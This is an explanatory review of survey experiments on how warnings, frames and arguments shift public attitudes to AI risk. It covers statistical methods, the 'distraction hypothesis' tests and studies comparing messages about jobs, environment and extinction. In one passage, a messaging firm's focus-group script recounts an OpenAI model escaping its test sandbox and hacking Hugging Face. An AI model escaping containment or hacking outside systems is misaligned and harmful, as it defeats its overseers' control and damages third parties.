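# Experiments on how information and arguments change attitudes to AI risk

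## What these experiments measure and how they work

Experiments on attitudes to AI risk show people a message about artificial intelligence and test whether it changes their answers to survey questions. The message may be a warning, an argument, a forecast, a news story or a demonstration of an AI system. "AI risk" covers possible harms ranging from lost jobs, biased decisions and misinformation to human extinction caused by AI systems that escape human control. Public debate about which of these harms deserve attention grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Academics, pollsters and campaigners have since tried to find out which messages change people's attitudes.

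A survey experiment randomly assigns who sees a message, so researchers can test whether the message changes attitudes to AI risk. An ordinary opinion poll can't show this. People who have read many warnings about AI may worry because of what they read, or they may have looked for warnings because they already worried.

### One imaginary experiment

Suppose a researcher recruits 1,000 adults online and randomly assigns 500 to a treatment group and 500 to a control group. The treatment group reads a short article in which scientists warn that advanced AI could escape human control. The control group reads nothing, though some researchers give it an irrelevant text so that both groups spend the same time reading. Both groups then rate, on a scale from 1 to 10, how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe for humanity.

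The control group's average answer is 4.0 and the treatment group's is 4.5, so the treatment effect, which is the difference between them, is 0.5 points. The researcher can attribute that difference to the article because random assignment has made the two groups roughly similar in traits such as age and anxiety. The control group's average is therefore an estimate of what the treatment group would have answered without the article. This estimate is unreliable if the article drives many people to quit the survey, since those who remain no longer resemble the control group.

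Half a point on a 10-point scale is hard to compare with three points on a percentage scale, so researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average. If the SD here is 2.5, the effect is (4.5 − 4.0) / 2.5 = 0.2 SD, which is small. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen treated person gives a higher answer than a randomly chosen control person about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the article had no effect. The average effect would be the same whether everyone raised their answer by half a point or one person in ten raised theirs by five points and the rest didn't change.

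A different 1,000 people would have produced a slightly different result, and the confidence interval shows this uncertainty. The standard error of the difference is 2.5 × √(1/500 + 1/500), or about 0.16 points. The 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors to each side, from 0.19 to 0.81 points, or 0.08 to 0.32 SD. If the researcher repeated the whole experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect. The effect is "statistically significant" because the interval doesn't include zero. With only 100 people per group, the same averages would give an interval from −0.19 to 1.19. That interval includes zero, but it also includes effects more than twice the size of the one observed, so an insignificant result from a small experiment is weak evidence that a message does nothing.

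Random assignment makes the two groups in an experiment comparable with each other, whereas random sampling makes the respondents resemble the population. Many researchers recruit from opt-in panels, which anyone can join to take surveys for pay. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, ran six well-known political experiments on three samples of US adults in June and July 2024, with 13,163 respondents in all. The typical respondent from Prolific, an opt-in panel, had taken 30 surveys in the previous month. The typical respondent from AmeriSpeak, whose members the research organisation NORC recruits at random, had taken two. Both samples nevertheless moved in the same direction in all six experiments, though not always by the same amount. An opt-in sample can thus be a fair guide to whether a message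 works, even when it is a poor guide to what share of the country holds a view.

### What researchers show people

The same six experiments, none of them about AI, include clear examples of three kinds of message that recur in research on AI. In one, respondents learned that foreign aid takes about 1% of the US federal budget. This is a fact treatment, which tests whether people hold their view because they lack a piece of information. Among people who answered only once, support for aid spending rose by 0.06 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the sample. A forecast works in a similar way. For example, a researcher might tell respondents that the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5%.

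A frame stresses one side of an issue. In one experiment, some respondents read that genetically modified crops could prevent blindness, while others read that the crops' health effects were uncertain. Support differed between the two groups by 0.14 to 0.18 on the same scale. Because nobody read a neutral text, we can't tell whether the hopeful frame raised support or the worrying one lowered it.

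To test a source cue, the researchers told respondents, without giving reasons, that Democrats tended to favour importing prescription drugs from Canada and Republicans tended to oppose it. The gap between the two parties' supporters widened by about 0.1. Such a cue can move two groups in opposite directions and leave the overall average almost unchanged, so an average effect near zero does not prove that nobody reacted.

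The remaining kind is an argument, which gives reasons but doesn't have to include new facts. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spent about 13 minutes summarising the case that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions.

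Real-life messages mix these elements, and so do the messages in many experiments. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed each treatment group five news headlines with their opening lines. One group saw only existential threats, another only immediate harms and a third only benefits, while the control group saw no headlines. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the comparison. A headline about scientists who fear extinction still combines a claim, a frame and a source, so the experiment measures their combined effect.

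### What they ask afterwards

"Concern about AI" can mean at least six things in this literature: how likely a harm is, how severe it would be, how much it worries the respondent, how high a priority it deserves, whether the respondent supports a particular policy, and what the respondent does.

Hoes and Gilardi began measuring likelihood and impact separately partway through their experiments. In the first experiment, in February 2024, they asked how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" various harms. They came to suspect that this question mixed likelihood with impact, so in the second, in May, they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it occurred. In June they asked all three questions. Respondents rated existential risks as less likely than immediate harms but about equal in impact, a pattern that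 a single score combining the two would have hidden.

Measures of worry are even more ambiguous, because someone who reports being "very concerned" about extinction may think it likely, or unlikely but terrible. In a 2023 YouGov poll about the end of humanity from any cause, 30% of adults under 30 thought it at least somewhat likely within a decade, compared with 13% of those aged 65 and over. The gap in concern was much larger, with 62% of the younger group concerned and 29% of the older group.

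Policy questions vary in how much commitment they require. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to place AI on a seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk", and to say separately how far they agreed that AI "requires regulation". People can agree with that without supporting any particular rule. More specific options reveal distinctions. In the September 2026 poll behind CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but very few wanted to stop AI completely, and respondents generally preferred to slow it down. Taking action requires more commitment than answering a question. Hoes and Gilardi recorded whether people supported a petition for responsible AI development and, separately, whether they signed one.

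The same person can think extinction from AI is unlikely and still want the world to treat it as a priority. Kestin and Soares asked their audience about both views. To measure priority, they asked whether people agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published this statement in May 2023 with the signatures of many AI researchers and company heads. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 people who completed both surveys agreed with it. Yet 43% had chosen a probability of extinction below 40%, where every answer option included the word "unlikely". At least 36% of these respondents must therefore have held both views (93 + 43 − 100).

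These people had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, but the general public had shown a similar pattern earlier. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,407 US adults in June 2023 and estimated that 59% of the public agreed with the same sentence. The median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 15%, though the most common answer was about 1%. In the same poll, 68% worried about AI in daily life only a little or not at all.

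This is consistent, since people also insure their houses against fires they do not expect. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts, in expectation, to 80 million deaths, which is easily enough to justify a place beside pandemics. Respondents can also call AI a priority without ranking anything else lower. When they have to choose between issues, the pattern can reverse. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* discusses a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026. In that poll, 27% called extinction from AI likely and 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all the voters polled called extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue. The title's "don't care" overstates this result, since a voter can care about AI and still rank two other issues above it.

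A warning may therefore make people think a risk is more likely without changing how much priority they give it, or the reverse. A claim that a message "increased concern" is hard to interpret without knowing which question respondents answered.

### Comparing groups, and comparing before with after

The imaginary experiment has a between-subjects design, in which different people see different things and each person answers once, afterwards. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, describe this design as the most common in political science but note that it needs many respondents.

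In a pre-post design, the same people answer before and after the message. Kestin and Soares used this design and found that their audience's mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with 29 people moving up and 6 moving down. Random variation would have moved about as many people down as up, so the shift was systematic. But without a control group, the design cannot separate persuasion from the social pressure of answering the same question again straight after a talk, a possibility the researchers acknowledge. It also cannot show whether the talk, the conversation or the audience's questions caused the change.

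Researchers can combine the two designs by assigning people at random and also measuring everyone's attitudes beforehand. Much of the spread in answers comes from stable differences between people, and researchers can use the first answers to subtract most of it. Adding a before-measure reduces the sample needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 SD from around 1,000 respondents to about 200 to 600.

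Many researchers avoided asking the same question twice because they feared that people would stick to their first answer to be consistent, or would guess the study's purpose and answer to suit it (a demand effect). Clifford and colleagues found no such distortion across six studies, but Jordan and colleagues, with far more respondents, found a little. The measured effect was smaller with the repeated question in 16 of their 18 comparisons, although most of the individual differences could have been due to chance. They still recommend the combined design for most purposes, because the gain in precision usually outweighs the bias. When a study of AI attitudes uses this design, the true effect may be somewhat larger than the published one.

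### Preregistration

A researcher who measures many outcomes can nearly always find one that changed. Preregistration guards against this. Before collecting data, researchers deposit a dated plan that lists their hypotheses, questions and method of analysis, and readers can later check the article against it.

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses across three experiments with 10,800 participants. Scientists conventionally call a result significant when its p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the message had no effect, is below 0.05. At that threshold, 69 tests of messages that had no effect would produce three or four significant results on average. Hoes and Gilardi therefore also published p-values adjusted for the number of tests. The adjustment raised one result's p-value from 0.04 to 0.25, so it was no longer significant.

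A plan cannot rescue a poor question. The item that blurred likelihood and impact was part of the first study, preregistration and all.

### Where American opinion stood in late 2026

Any message tested in the United States now reaches an audience that leans towards concern. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys from that year, all with randomly recruited respondents, and found more negative than positive views in each. In Pew Research Center's June poll of adults, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 9% were more excited and 37% chose the middle answer. Quinnipiac University's March question had no such popular middle option, and 55% of respondents expected more harm than good while 34% expected the opposite. Only one of the five surveys, an Ipsos poll from October, dates from the autumn.

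Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* shows that the share of Americans who are "more concerned" rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed within two points of that level since.

Poll results on extinction depend heavily on the outcome measured. In a separate Quinnipiac poll in September 2026, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Roser takes this to mean that 73% believe there is a risk, which is fair if "a risk" means any chance above zero. In the October Ipsos poll, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction. The surveys also differ in timing, method and wording, but a 40-point gap is about what one would expect between a question about concern and one about high risk.

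Ratings of how important it is to control AI are already near the top of the scale. In an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. If a warning has only a small effect on this measure, that may be only a ceiling effect, because few people are left to persuade. A warning can still change many people's estimates of how likely a catastrophe is.

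## What warnings of catastrophe do to perceived risk

People who have just read or watched a warning that AI could destroy humanity tend to rate that danger higher than they did before, or higher than people who saw no warning. The increase is modest in the large randomised experiments and harder to interpret in the earlier surveys, which had no control group. Researchers have also looked at whether extinction warnings draw concern away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation, as critics fear.

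### Early before-and-after surveys

Alexia Georgiadis ran ten small surveys in December 2022 for the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that campaigns to reduce the risk of human extinction. According to the organisation's *Paper Summary*, each survey had 50 American or Dutch participants, who answered questions before and after reading an article or watching a video about the dangers of AI. The material included a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's warning, a video of Elon Musk, and articles from Vox and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

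Georgiadis asked participants to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century. She counted a participant's awareness as increased if they named AI only after seeing the material, or ranked it higher than before. Awareness increased in 26% to 64% of participants, depending on the item, with an average of 40%. Participants' average estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

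The share with "increased awareness" tends to overstate the effect because it counts every upward move and treats every downward move as no effect. If a useless video left 60% of answers unchanged and random variation moved 20% up and 20% down, this method would still show increased awareness in 20% of viewers. The question also makes a rise easy to produce, since more than 90% of participants hadn't mentioned AI beforehand, and anyone who has just watched a video about extinction from AI will easily think of AI when asked what might cause extinction. The change in average probability is more informative because downward moves offset upward ones, but without a control group it may still include a demand effect.

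The comparison between items is also weak because each survey had only 50 people. If the true share were 40%, survey results would often fall anywhere from 26% to 54%, so chance could account for much of the variation between articles and videos.

The Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven new items. The average probability rose after all seven, by about 4 percentage points for the weakest items and 11 for an essay in Time by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of extinction from AI. Concern on a scale from 0 to 10 rose by between 0.7 and 1.5 points. Random variation alone is unlikely to have produced such consistent increases, but the demand effect may still have contributed, because it would push the answers in the same direction every time.

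### Three randomised experiments

Hoes and Gilardi added the missing control group. Their first study, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. They recruited everyone through Prolific, balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and barred people from taking part twice. In each study, they randomly assigned participants to see different sets of five headlines or none at all.

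The headlines about existential threats raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, a measure that mixes likelihood with impact. On a 1-to-5 scale, the effect was 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third, and both effects remained significant after adjustment for multiple tests. The third study also used a 1-to-10 scale, on which the effect was 0.31 points but did not remain significant after the adjustment.

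These effects are small. A scale from 1 to 5 spans four points, so 0.28 points is 7% of its range. If the standard deviation was about 1.2 points, which is plausible for a five-point scale, the effect was a little over 0.2 SD, similar to the effect of the imaginary article about AI escaping human control. On the ten-point scale, 0.31 points is only about 3% of the range. It seems fairly certain that the effect exists, since it appeared in two separate samples four months apart, but its size depends on how researchers ask the question.

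The headlines were also a mild treatment compared with the whole articles and videos in Georgiadis's surveys. A longer and more persuasive warning might have a larger effect. But Hoes and Gilardi asked their questions right after people read the headlines, when any effect is likely to be strongest.

### The distraction hypothesis

In 2023 the magazine Noema published an essay, *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk*, which argued that a focus on extinction "could distract regulators, the public and other AI researchers" from mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse of AI. Hoes and Gilardi call this idea the distraction hypothesis. As a claim about the public, it needs three premises:

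1. Warnings of extinction make people take catastrophic risks from AI more seriously.
2. People have limited concern to spend on AI, so greater concern about extinction leaves less for present harms.
3. When the public is less concerned about present harms, governments and companies come under less pressure to deal with them.

If all three premises are true, extinction warnings weaken the pressure to deal with present harms. The effect on perceived capability supports the first premise. To test the second, Hoes and Gilardi compared ratings of *immediate* harms between the group that saw existential headlines and the control group, a test they had preregistered in all three studies. A negative number in the table means that people who read about existential threats rated immediate harms lower than the control group did, as the hypothesis predicts.

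| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 (February 2024) | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Capability | 3 (June 2024) | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 (June 2024) | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 (May 2024) | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 (June 2024) | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
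| Impact | 2 (May 2024) | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 (June 2024) | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven effects are positive. Only one, in the first study, clearly remained significant after adjustment. People who had read about existential threats also thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm, which is the opposite of distraction, perhaps because a frightening story about a technology makes its other dangers more believable. This effect was smaller in the third study and was not significant after adjustment, so the evidence that extinction warnings increase concern about present harms is also weak.

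Hoes and Gilardi ran a factor analysis, a method for finding which answers tend to rise and fall together. Ratings of existential risks formed one cluster and ratings of immediate risks another, so the spillover is not simply a sign that respondents failed to tell the two kinds of risk apart.

The result closest to supporting the distraction hypothesis is the 0.42-point fall in the perceived impact of immediate harms in the second study. It is the largest effect in the table, although a point on a ten-point scale is a smaller change than a point on a five-point scale. Its adjusted p-value of 0.051 just misses the conventional threshold of 0.05, but it is practically the same evidence as a p-value of 0.049. In the same study, the existential headlines seemed to increase the perceived likelihood of immediate harms by 0.36 points. Perhaps reading about extinction made bias and misinformation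 seem more probable but less grave by comparison. This would be a narrower kind of distraction than the one critics describe, because people would still expect present harms but think they matter less.

The third study tested that idea with a larger sample, and the fall did not reappear. The estimate for impact was slightly positive, at 0.11 points. Chance could reasonably explain the earlier result, because the most striking of many results is usually partly luck and tends to shrink when researchers repeat the test. But the studies also differed in two ways, either of which might have affected the answers. Participants in the second study were half British and each rated only one randomly chosen statement about each kind of outcome, while those in the third were all American and rated every statement.

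### How much distraction the results leave possible

Hoes and Gilardi claim in their title that existential narratives "do not distract", but in their results section they report finding no consistent evidence of systematic distraction. The second claim is weaker, because a real effect can fail to reach statistical significance.

Adjusting for multiple tests is a sensible precaution when researchers claim to have found an effect, but it makes this problem worse when a study's main conclusion is that there was no effect. Here the adjustment changed the result most favourable to the distraction hypothesis from clearly significant to narrowly insignificant.

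An equivalence test assumes that there is an effect large enough to matter, and checks whether the data rule it out. The researcher first chooses the smallest effect that would matter, say 0.3 points on the ten-point scale. In the usual version, the 90% confidence interval must then lie entirely between −0.3 and +0.3. For the distraction hypothesis only the lower limit matters, because the worry is that extinction warnings reduce concern about bias. Statisticians call this one-sided version a non-inferiority test.

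The published effects and p-values allow a rough calculation of 90% intervals. In the third study, the effect on perceived impact was 0.11 with a p-value of 0.45, which implies a standard error of about 0.15 and an interval from about −0.13 to +0.35. The same calculation gives −0.14 to +0.28 for likelihood and −0.07 to +0.35 for capability on the ten-point scale. On all three measures, the intervals rule out a fall of more than about 0.15 points, which is less than 2% of the scale. Taken alone, the third study is good evidence against any sizeable distraction of the kind these questions can detect.

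In the second study, however, the interval for perceived impact lies wholly below zero and extends to a fall of perhaps 0.67 points. The gap between the two studies is 0.53 points, about two and a half times its standard error, and chance alone would produce a gap that wide only about once in a hundred comparisons. Averaging the two with equal weight gives a fall of about 0.16 points, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.36 to +0.05. That range includes both no effect and a fall about as large as the 0.31-point rise in perceived existential capability on the same scale. The results for perceived impact therefore don't rule out that extinction warnings make present harms seem slightly less serious. None of the three studies shows any sign of a fall in perceived likelihood or capability.

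A formal equivalence test would require researchers to choose a limit, whether 0.3 points or another, before seeing the data. Otherwise they could pick whichever limit gives the answer they want.

More precise numbers would also not change the fact that participants in these studies don't have to trade one concern off against another. They can give both extinction and biased decisions a 10. Attention is limited, however, and someone who spends an evening reading about superintelligence has less time to read about facial recognition. The direct questions about immediate harms also work against distraction by reminding participants of those harms. Hoes and Gilardi included rankings, which force a choice, in their first two studies, but their main test of the hypothesis used the ratings.

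The experiments measure only the effect of five additional headlines, because the control group had also lived through more than a year of public warnings about extinction before the first study began. If those warnings had already drawn people's concern away from present harms, they would have affected both groups equally, and comparing the groups would not reveal the change.

Some descriptions of the study also confuse its test of whether warnings distract people from present harms with a separate finding about which risks people rate higher. The University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, quotes Gilardi as saying that respondents are "much more worried" about present risks. But respondents rated present harms as more likely, not as greater in impact, and someone who greatly fears extinction could reasonably do the same. A higher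 rating for present harms also does not show whether warnings of catastrophe lower that rating. Hoes was more careful in the same press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

### Distraction in politics and institutions

Many critics of extinction warnings worried less about survey answers than about who sets the political agenda. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the critics' argument from newspaper articles, blogs and a 2023 editorial in Nature. In this version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI systems that do not yet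 exist. A further premise is that these four effects distract from present harms. None of the effects concerns how likely or serious ordinary citizens think those harms are, so the argument could succeed even if Hoes and Gilardi had proved that headlines do not distract anyone.

Swoboda and colleagues examined each supposed effect by asking whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract from present harms. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. They accept that executives are prominent in policy debates, but reply that executives in many industries had such influence long before anyone discussed extinction from AI. They add that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products.

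On legislation, they cite California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. They conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported" but allow that some trade-offs are real. Cleaning biased text out of training data, for example, may do little to prevent a catastrophe.

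Their examples are useful evidence against the claim that politicians have *ignored* present harms. They are weaker evidence against the claim that politicians would have done more if nobody had talked about extinction, because we can't observe what California would have done without that debate. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, although this doesn't determine whether the paper's arguments are sound.

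The dispute has continued since the survey experiments appeared. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argued in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, that extreme positions about superintelligence weaken AI governance. They added that they also take long-term risks seriously. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence that extinction warnings do not distract individuals, but leaves open whether they divert funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

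That division seems right, but a survey experiment could still test one link in the institutional argument. For instance, researchers could give randomly chosen legislators' aides or grant officers a warning about extinction, then ask them to divide a fixed budget between risks. Unlike rating scales, a fixed budget would require them to trade off one risk against another.

### Warnings tested in 2025 and 2026

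Hoes and Gilardi did their fieldwork more than two years ago, and no study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat their central comparison. They showed existential warnings to some people and nothing to others, and had both groups rate AI's present harms. Newer studies of catastrophe warnings address other questions or lack an untreated group.

Noah Wilson ran a pilot study, probably in early 2025, in which 100 Americans each read one of four short texts about catastrophic risks from AI. He recruited 80 of them through Prolific, and the other 20 were friends and family. After about three minutes of reading, 79% said the text had made them more concerned, including 21% who said "much more concerned". Wilson concludes that a brief explanation can shift public opinion.

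Wilson's design can't support a claim that strong. He randomly assigned people to texts, but every text was a warning, and he asked people how the text had changed their views instead of measuring those views before and after. People are poor judges of what changed their minds, and asking about a text's effect encourages them to report one. Wilson also cites a "medium" effect size (Cohen's f) of 0.228 as evidence that the texts worked, but this statistic measures how much responses differed between the four texts. It would be zero if all four had frightened people equally, however strongly. The differences between the texts were not statistically significant.

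*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes a survey experiment in which participants gave their views on AI, read a packet of material such as news features and white papers, and then answered again. The researchers chose material that stressed risk and varied whether it described AI in human terms. This design can show whether the wording of a warning matters, but it can't isolate the effect of the warning itself, because participants who read the plainer wording also read about risks.

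Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at the Harvard event in March 2026. The median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, while the mean rose by 6 points. The median rose more partly because the answer options were far apart, and a median can jump when a few people near the middle move up one option. Like Georgiadis's surveys, the study had no control group.

The most recent evidence comes from focus groups described in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). The messaging firm played scripts to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions moment by moment. In the first round, in late July, the part about future catastrophe relied on warnings from the heads of AI companies and failed to convince conservatives. For the second round, in August, the firm replaced those warnings with an account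 of how an OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox", a closed test environment, and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Engagious reports that the catastrophic risks then no longer seemed implausible, even though most participants had not heard of the incident.

If that result is correct, it would help explain why five headlines moved ratings so little in 2024. People may dismiss a prediction of catastrophe until they hear of something similar that has already happened. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script. The new version acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that it is dehumanising. The firm also didn't assign participants to the two versions at random, so it cannot separate the effect of the Hugging Face story from that of the other changes or of differences between the groups. A cheap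 randomised test could give half the respondents the old script and the other half the same script with only that story added.

Campaigners also want to know whether warnings lead people to act, which can't be inferred from higher risk ratings alone. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that communication centred on existential risk has failed to produce sustained public mobilisation, and that campaigns should talk about more concrete harms instead.

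## How the harm named and the tone change the response

Warnings about AI differ in the harm they describe and in their tone. A writer could describe either lost jobs or extinction in a frightening or a hopeful way, but a text about extinction is usually more frightening than one about retraining. An experiment can separate the effects of harm and tone only if it varies one and holds the other constant, and few experiments on AI do this cleanly.

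### Which harm people say would make them act

Trippenbach and colleagues base their advice to talk about concrete harms partly on a survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. It tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The survey used maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff). In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones that would do most and least to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a local representative. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, those about children also scored well, and those about existential risk scored lowest.

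Only the choice of which messages appeared side by side was random. No group read only about jobs, and there was no control group, so the scores are not treatment effects. They rank the messages by people's predictions about their own behaviour. If the extinction messages would lead 30% of readers to sign a petition and all the others would lead 35% to sign, extinction could still finish clearly last, because MaxDiff records which message people pick but not how large the difference is. It would also rank one message first even if none of them would lead anyone to sign anything.

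Three sentences are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. A single message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, sharply lowered the mental health score. Without it, respondents picked the theme as best and worst about equally often. One badly chosen sentence about extinction could have lowered the existential risk score in the same way, although that theme ranked worst or second worst in most demographic groups. Among people aged 18 to 24 it ranked fourth out of six, which contradicts the abstract's claim that it was the weakest theme "across all demographics".

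The middling score for weapons of mass destruction doesn't fully fit the idea that people don't respond to catastrophes. Perhaps such weapons are easier to picture than a rogue AI, since people know what happened to Hiroshima. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that worries about global security at the time also raised the score.

The authors have a stake in the subject. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public over AI risk. One works for the campaign agency Blue State, and another for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that advises on technology policy. Their stake is a reason to examine the design closely, though campaigners also have good reason to avoid a message that fails.

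### The strongest warning depends on the outcome

The message test did not measure perceived risk, and a ranking by perceived risk could be quite different. In Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026), around seven in ten or more Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up 7 points in two years. A warning about jobs therefore has fewer people left to convince, but it may still remind those who already expect losses of a reason to act. Extinction warnings may instead change beliefs without prompting action. The headlines that Hoes and Gilardi tested made people think AI more capable of existential harm, but a person can accept that without contacting a politician.

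Harms can also rank differently on worry and on willingness to act. In the Seismic Foundation's survey of about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025, 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. In a later British trial that measured willingness to act, jobs ranked above relationships.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a randomised, preregistered trial that the research group Social Change Lab ran in March 2026. The trial measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about harms from AI. Environmental damage scored 100 on the trial's index, jobs 58, relationships 38 and extinction 14. These scores seem to be relative to the highest-scoring harm, so 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers would act, or that the extinction text had no effect. More than a quarter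 of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but we can't tell from that overall figure which harm persuaded them.

The British trial was probably large enough to detect modest differences. Social Change Lab's funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, planned eight groups for each experiment. If the trial kept that number, each group had about 430 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.2 standard deviations between any two groups.

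Extinction ranked last in both studies, which used different methods in different countries, so its weakness as a call to action is unlikely to be an accident of one survey. The evidence that jobs are the strongest theme is weaker, because the American test compared jobs with only five other themes, none of them environmental. Another online experiment, by Brodeur and co-authors, suggests that this omission also matters for policy views, since negative messages about AI's environmental effects increased support for regulation and reduced support for government subsidies.

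There are other reasons to doubt that fear of losing one's job leads to political action. In focus groups run by Trippenbach and colleagues, participants were deeply concerned about work but rarely connected it to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2025) report in *Perceiving AI as labour-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* that Europeans who see AI as replacing labour tend to be less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology. These survey results don't establish which came first, but if worry about jobs reliably mobilised people, one would expect the opposite pattern.

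A field experiment could measure action directly. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes one that reached more than 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities. The researchers varied the wording and images of advertisements for local climate events to see which encouraged people to engage. An AI campaign could run separate advertisements about jobs, children and extinction, and count the signatures each one brought in.

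### Articles about benefits and articles about risks

Researchers need a control group to tell whether even the top-ranked warning changes anyone's mind. In a preregistered experiment in May 2024, researchers randomly assigned American adults to read either a definition of AI alone or the definition followed by one of two mock news articles of just over 400 words. One article praised AI's benefits for health care, work, public safety and education. The other covered the same topics but stressed risks such as medical errors, surveillance and students who never learn to write.

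Everyone then answered on scales from 1 to 7. The table gives the average difference from the control group, in points.

| Answer | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have positive effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| AI's benefits outweigh its risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | no significant fall | +0.21 |
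| Scientists should understand future problems before releasing more AI | no significant effect | +0.31 |

The second and third rows have identical figures, which could be a coincidence but may be a copying error in the published paper. The risks article had the larger effect in every row. It also reduced trust in science by 0.22 points, while the benefits article did not change that trust.

A fall of 0.80 points is 13% of the scale's range, far more than the effect Hoes and Gilardi found from five headlines. The article's greater length may partly explain the difference. In an earlier experiment, 55% of people who read a one-sentence warning that AI could disrupt lives and even end humanity supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who saw no message. But the effect was largest on questions about the same topics as the article. Someone who has just read that AI will harm schools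 needs little persuasion to give a more negative answer about education a minute later.

Support for regulation rose by only 3.5% of the scale's range. People can turn against a technology without concluding that the federal government should control it, though a ceiling effect might also have limited the increase. The benefits article made people more favourable to AI but did not reduce their support for regulation.

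The researchers excluded inattentive readers by removing anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. This may have distorted the comparison, because the filter could not apply to the control group. The analysis included 1,330 people in the control group but only 829 and 877 in the two article groups. If the researchers assigned equal numbers to each group, the filter must have removed many hurried readers from the article groups while similar people stayed in the control group.

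The experiment also can't say which harm did the work, because each article combined several topics.

### What else happens when jobs disappear

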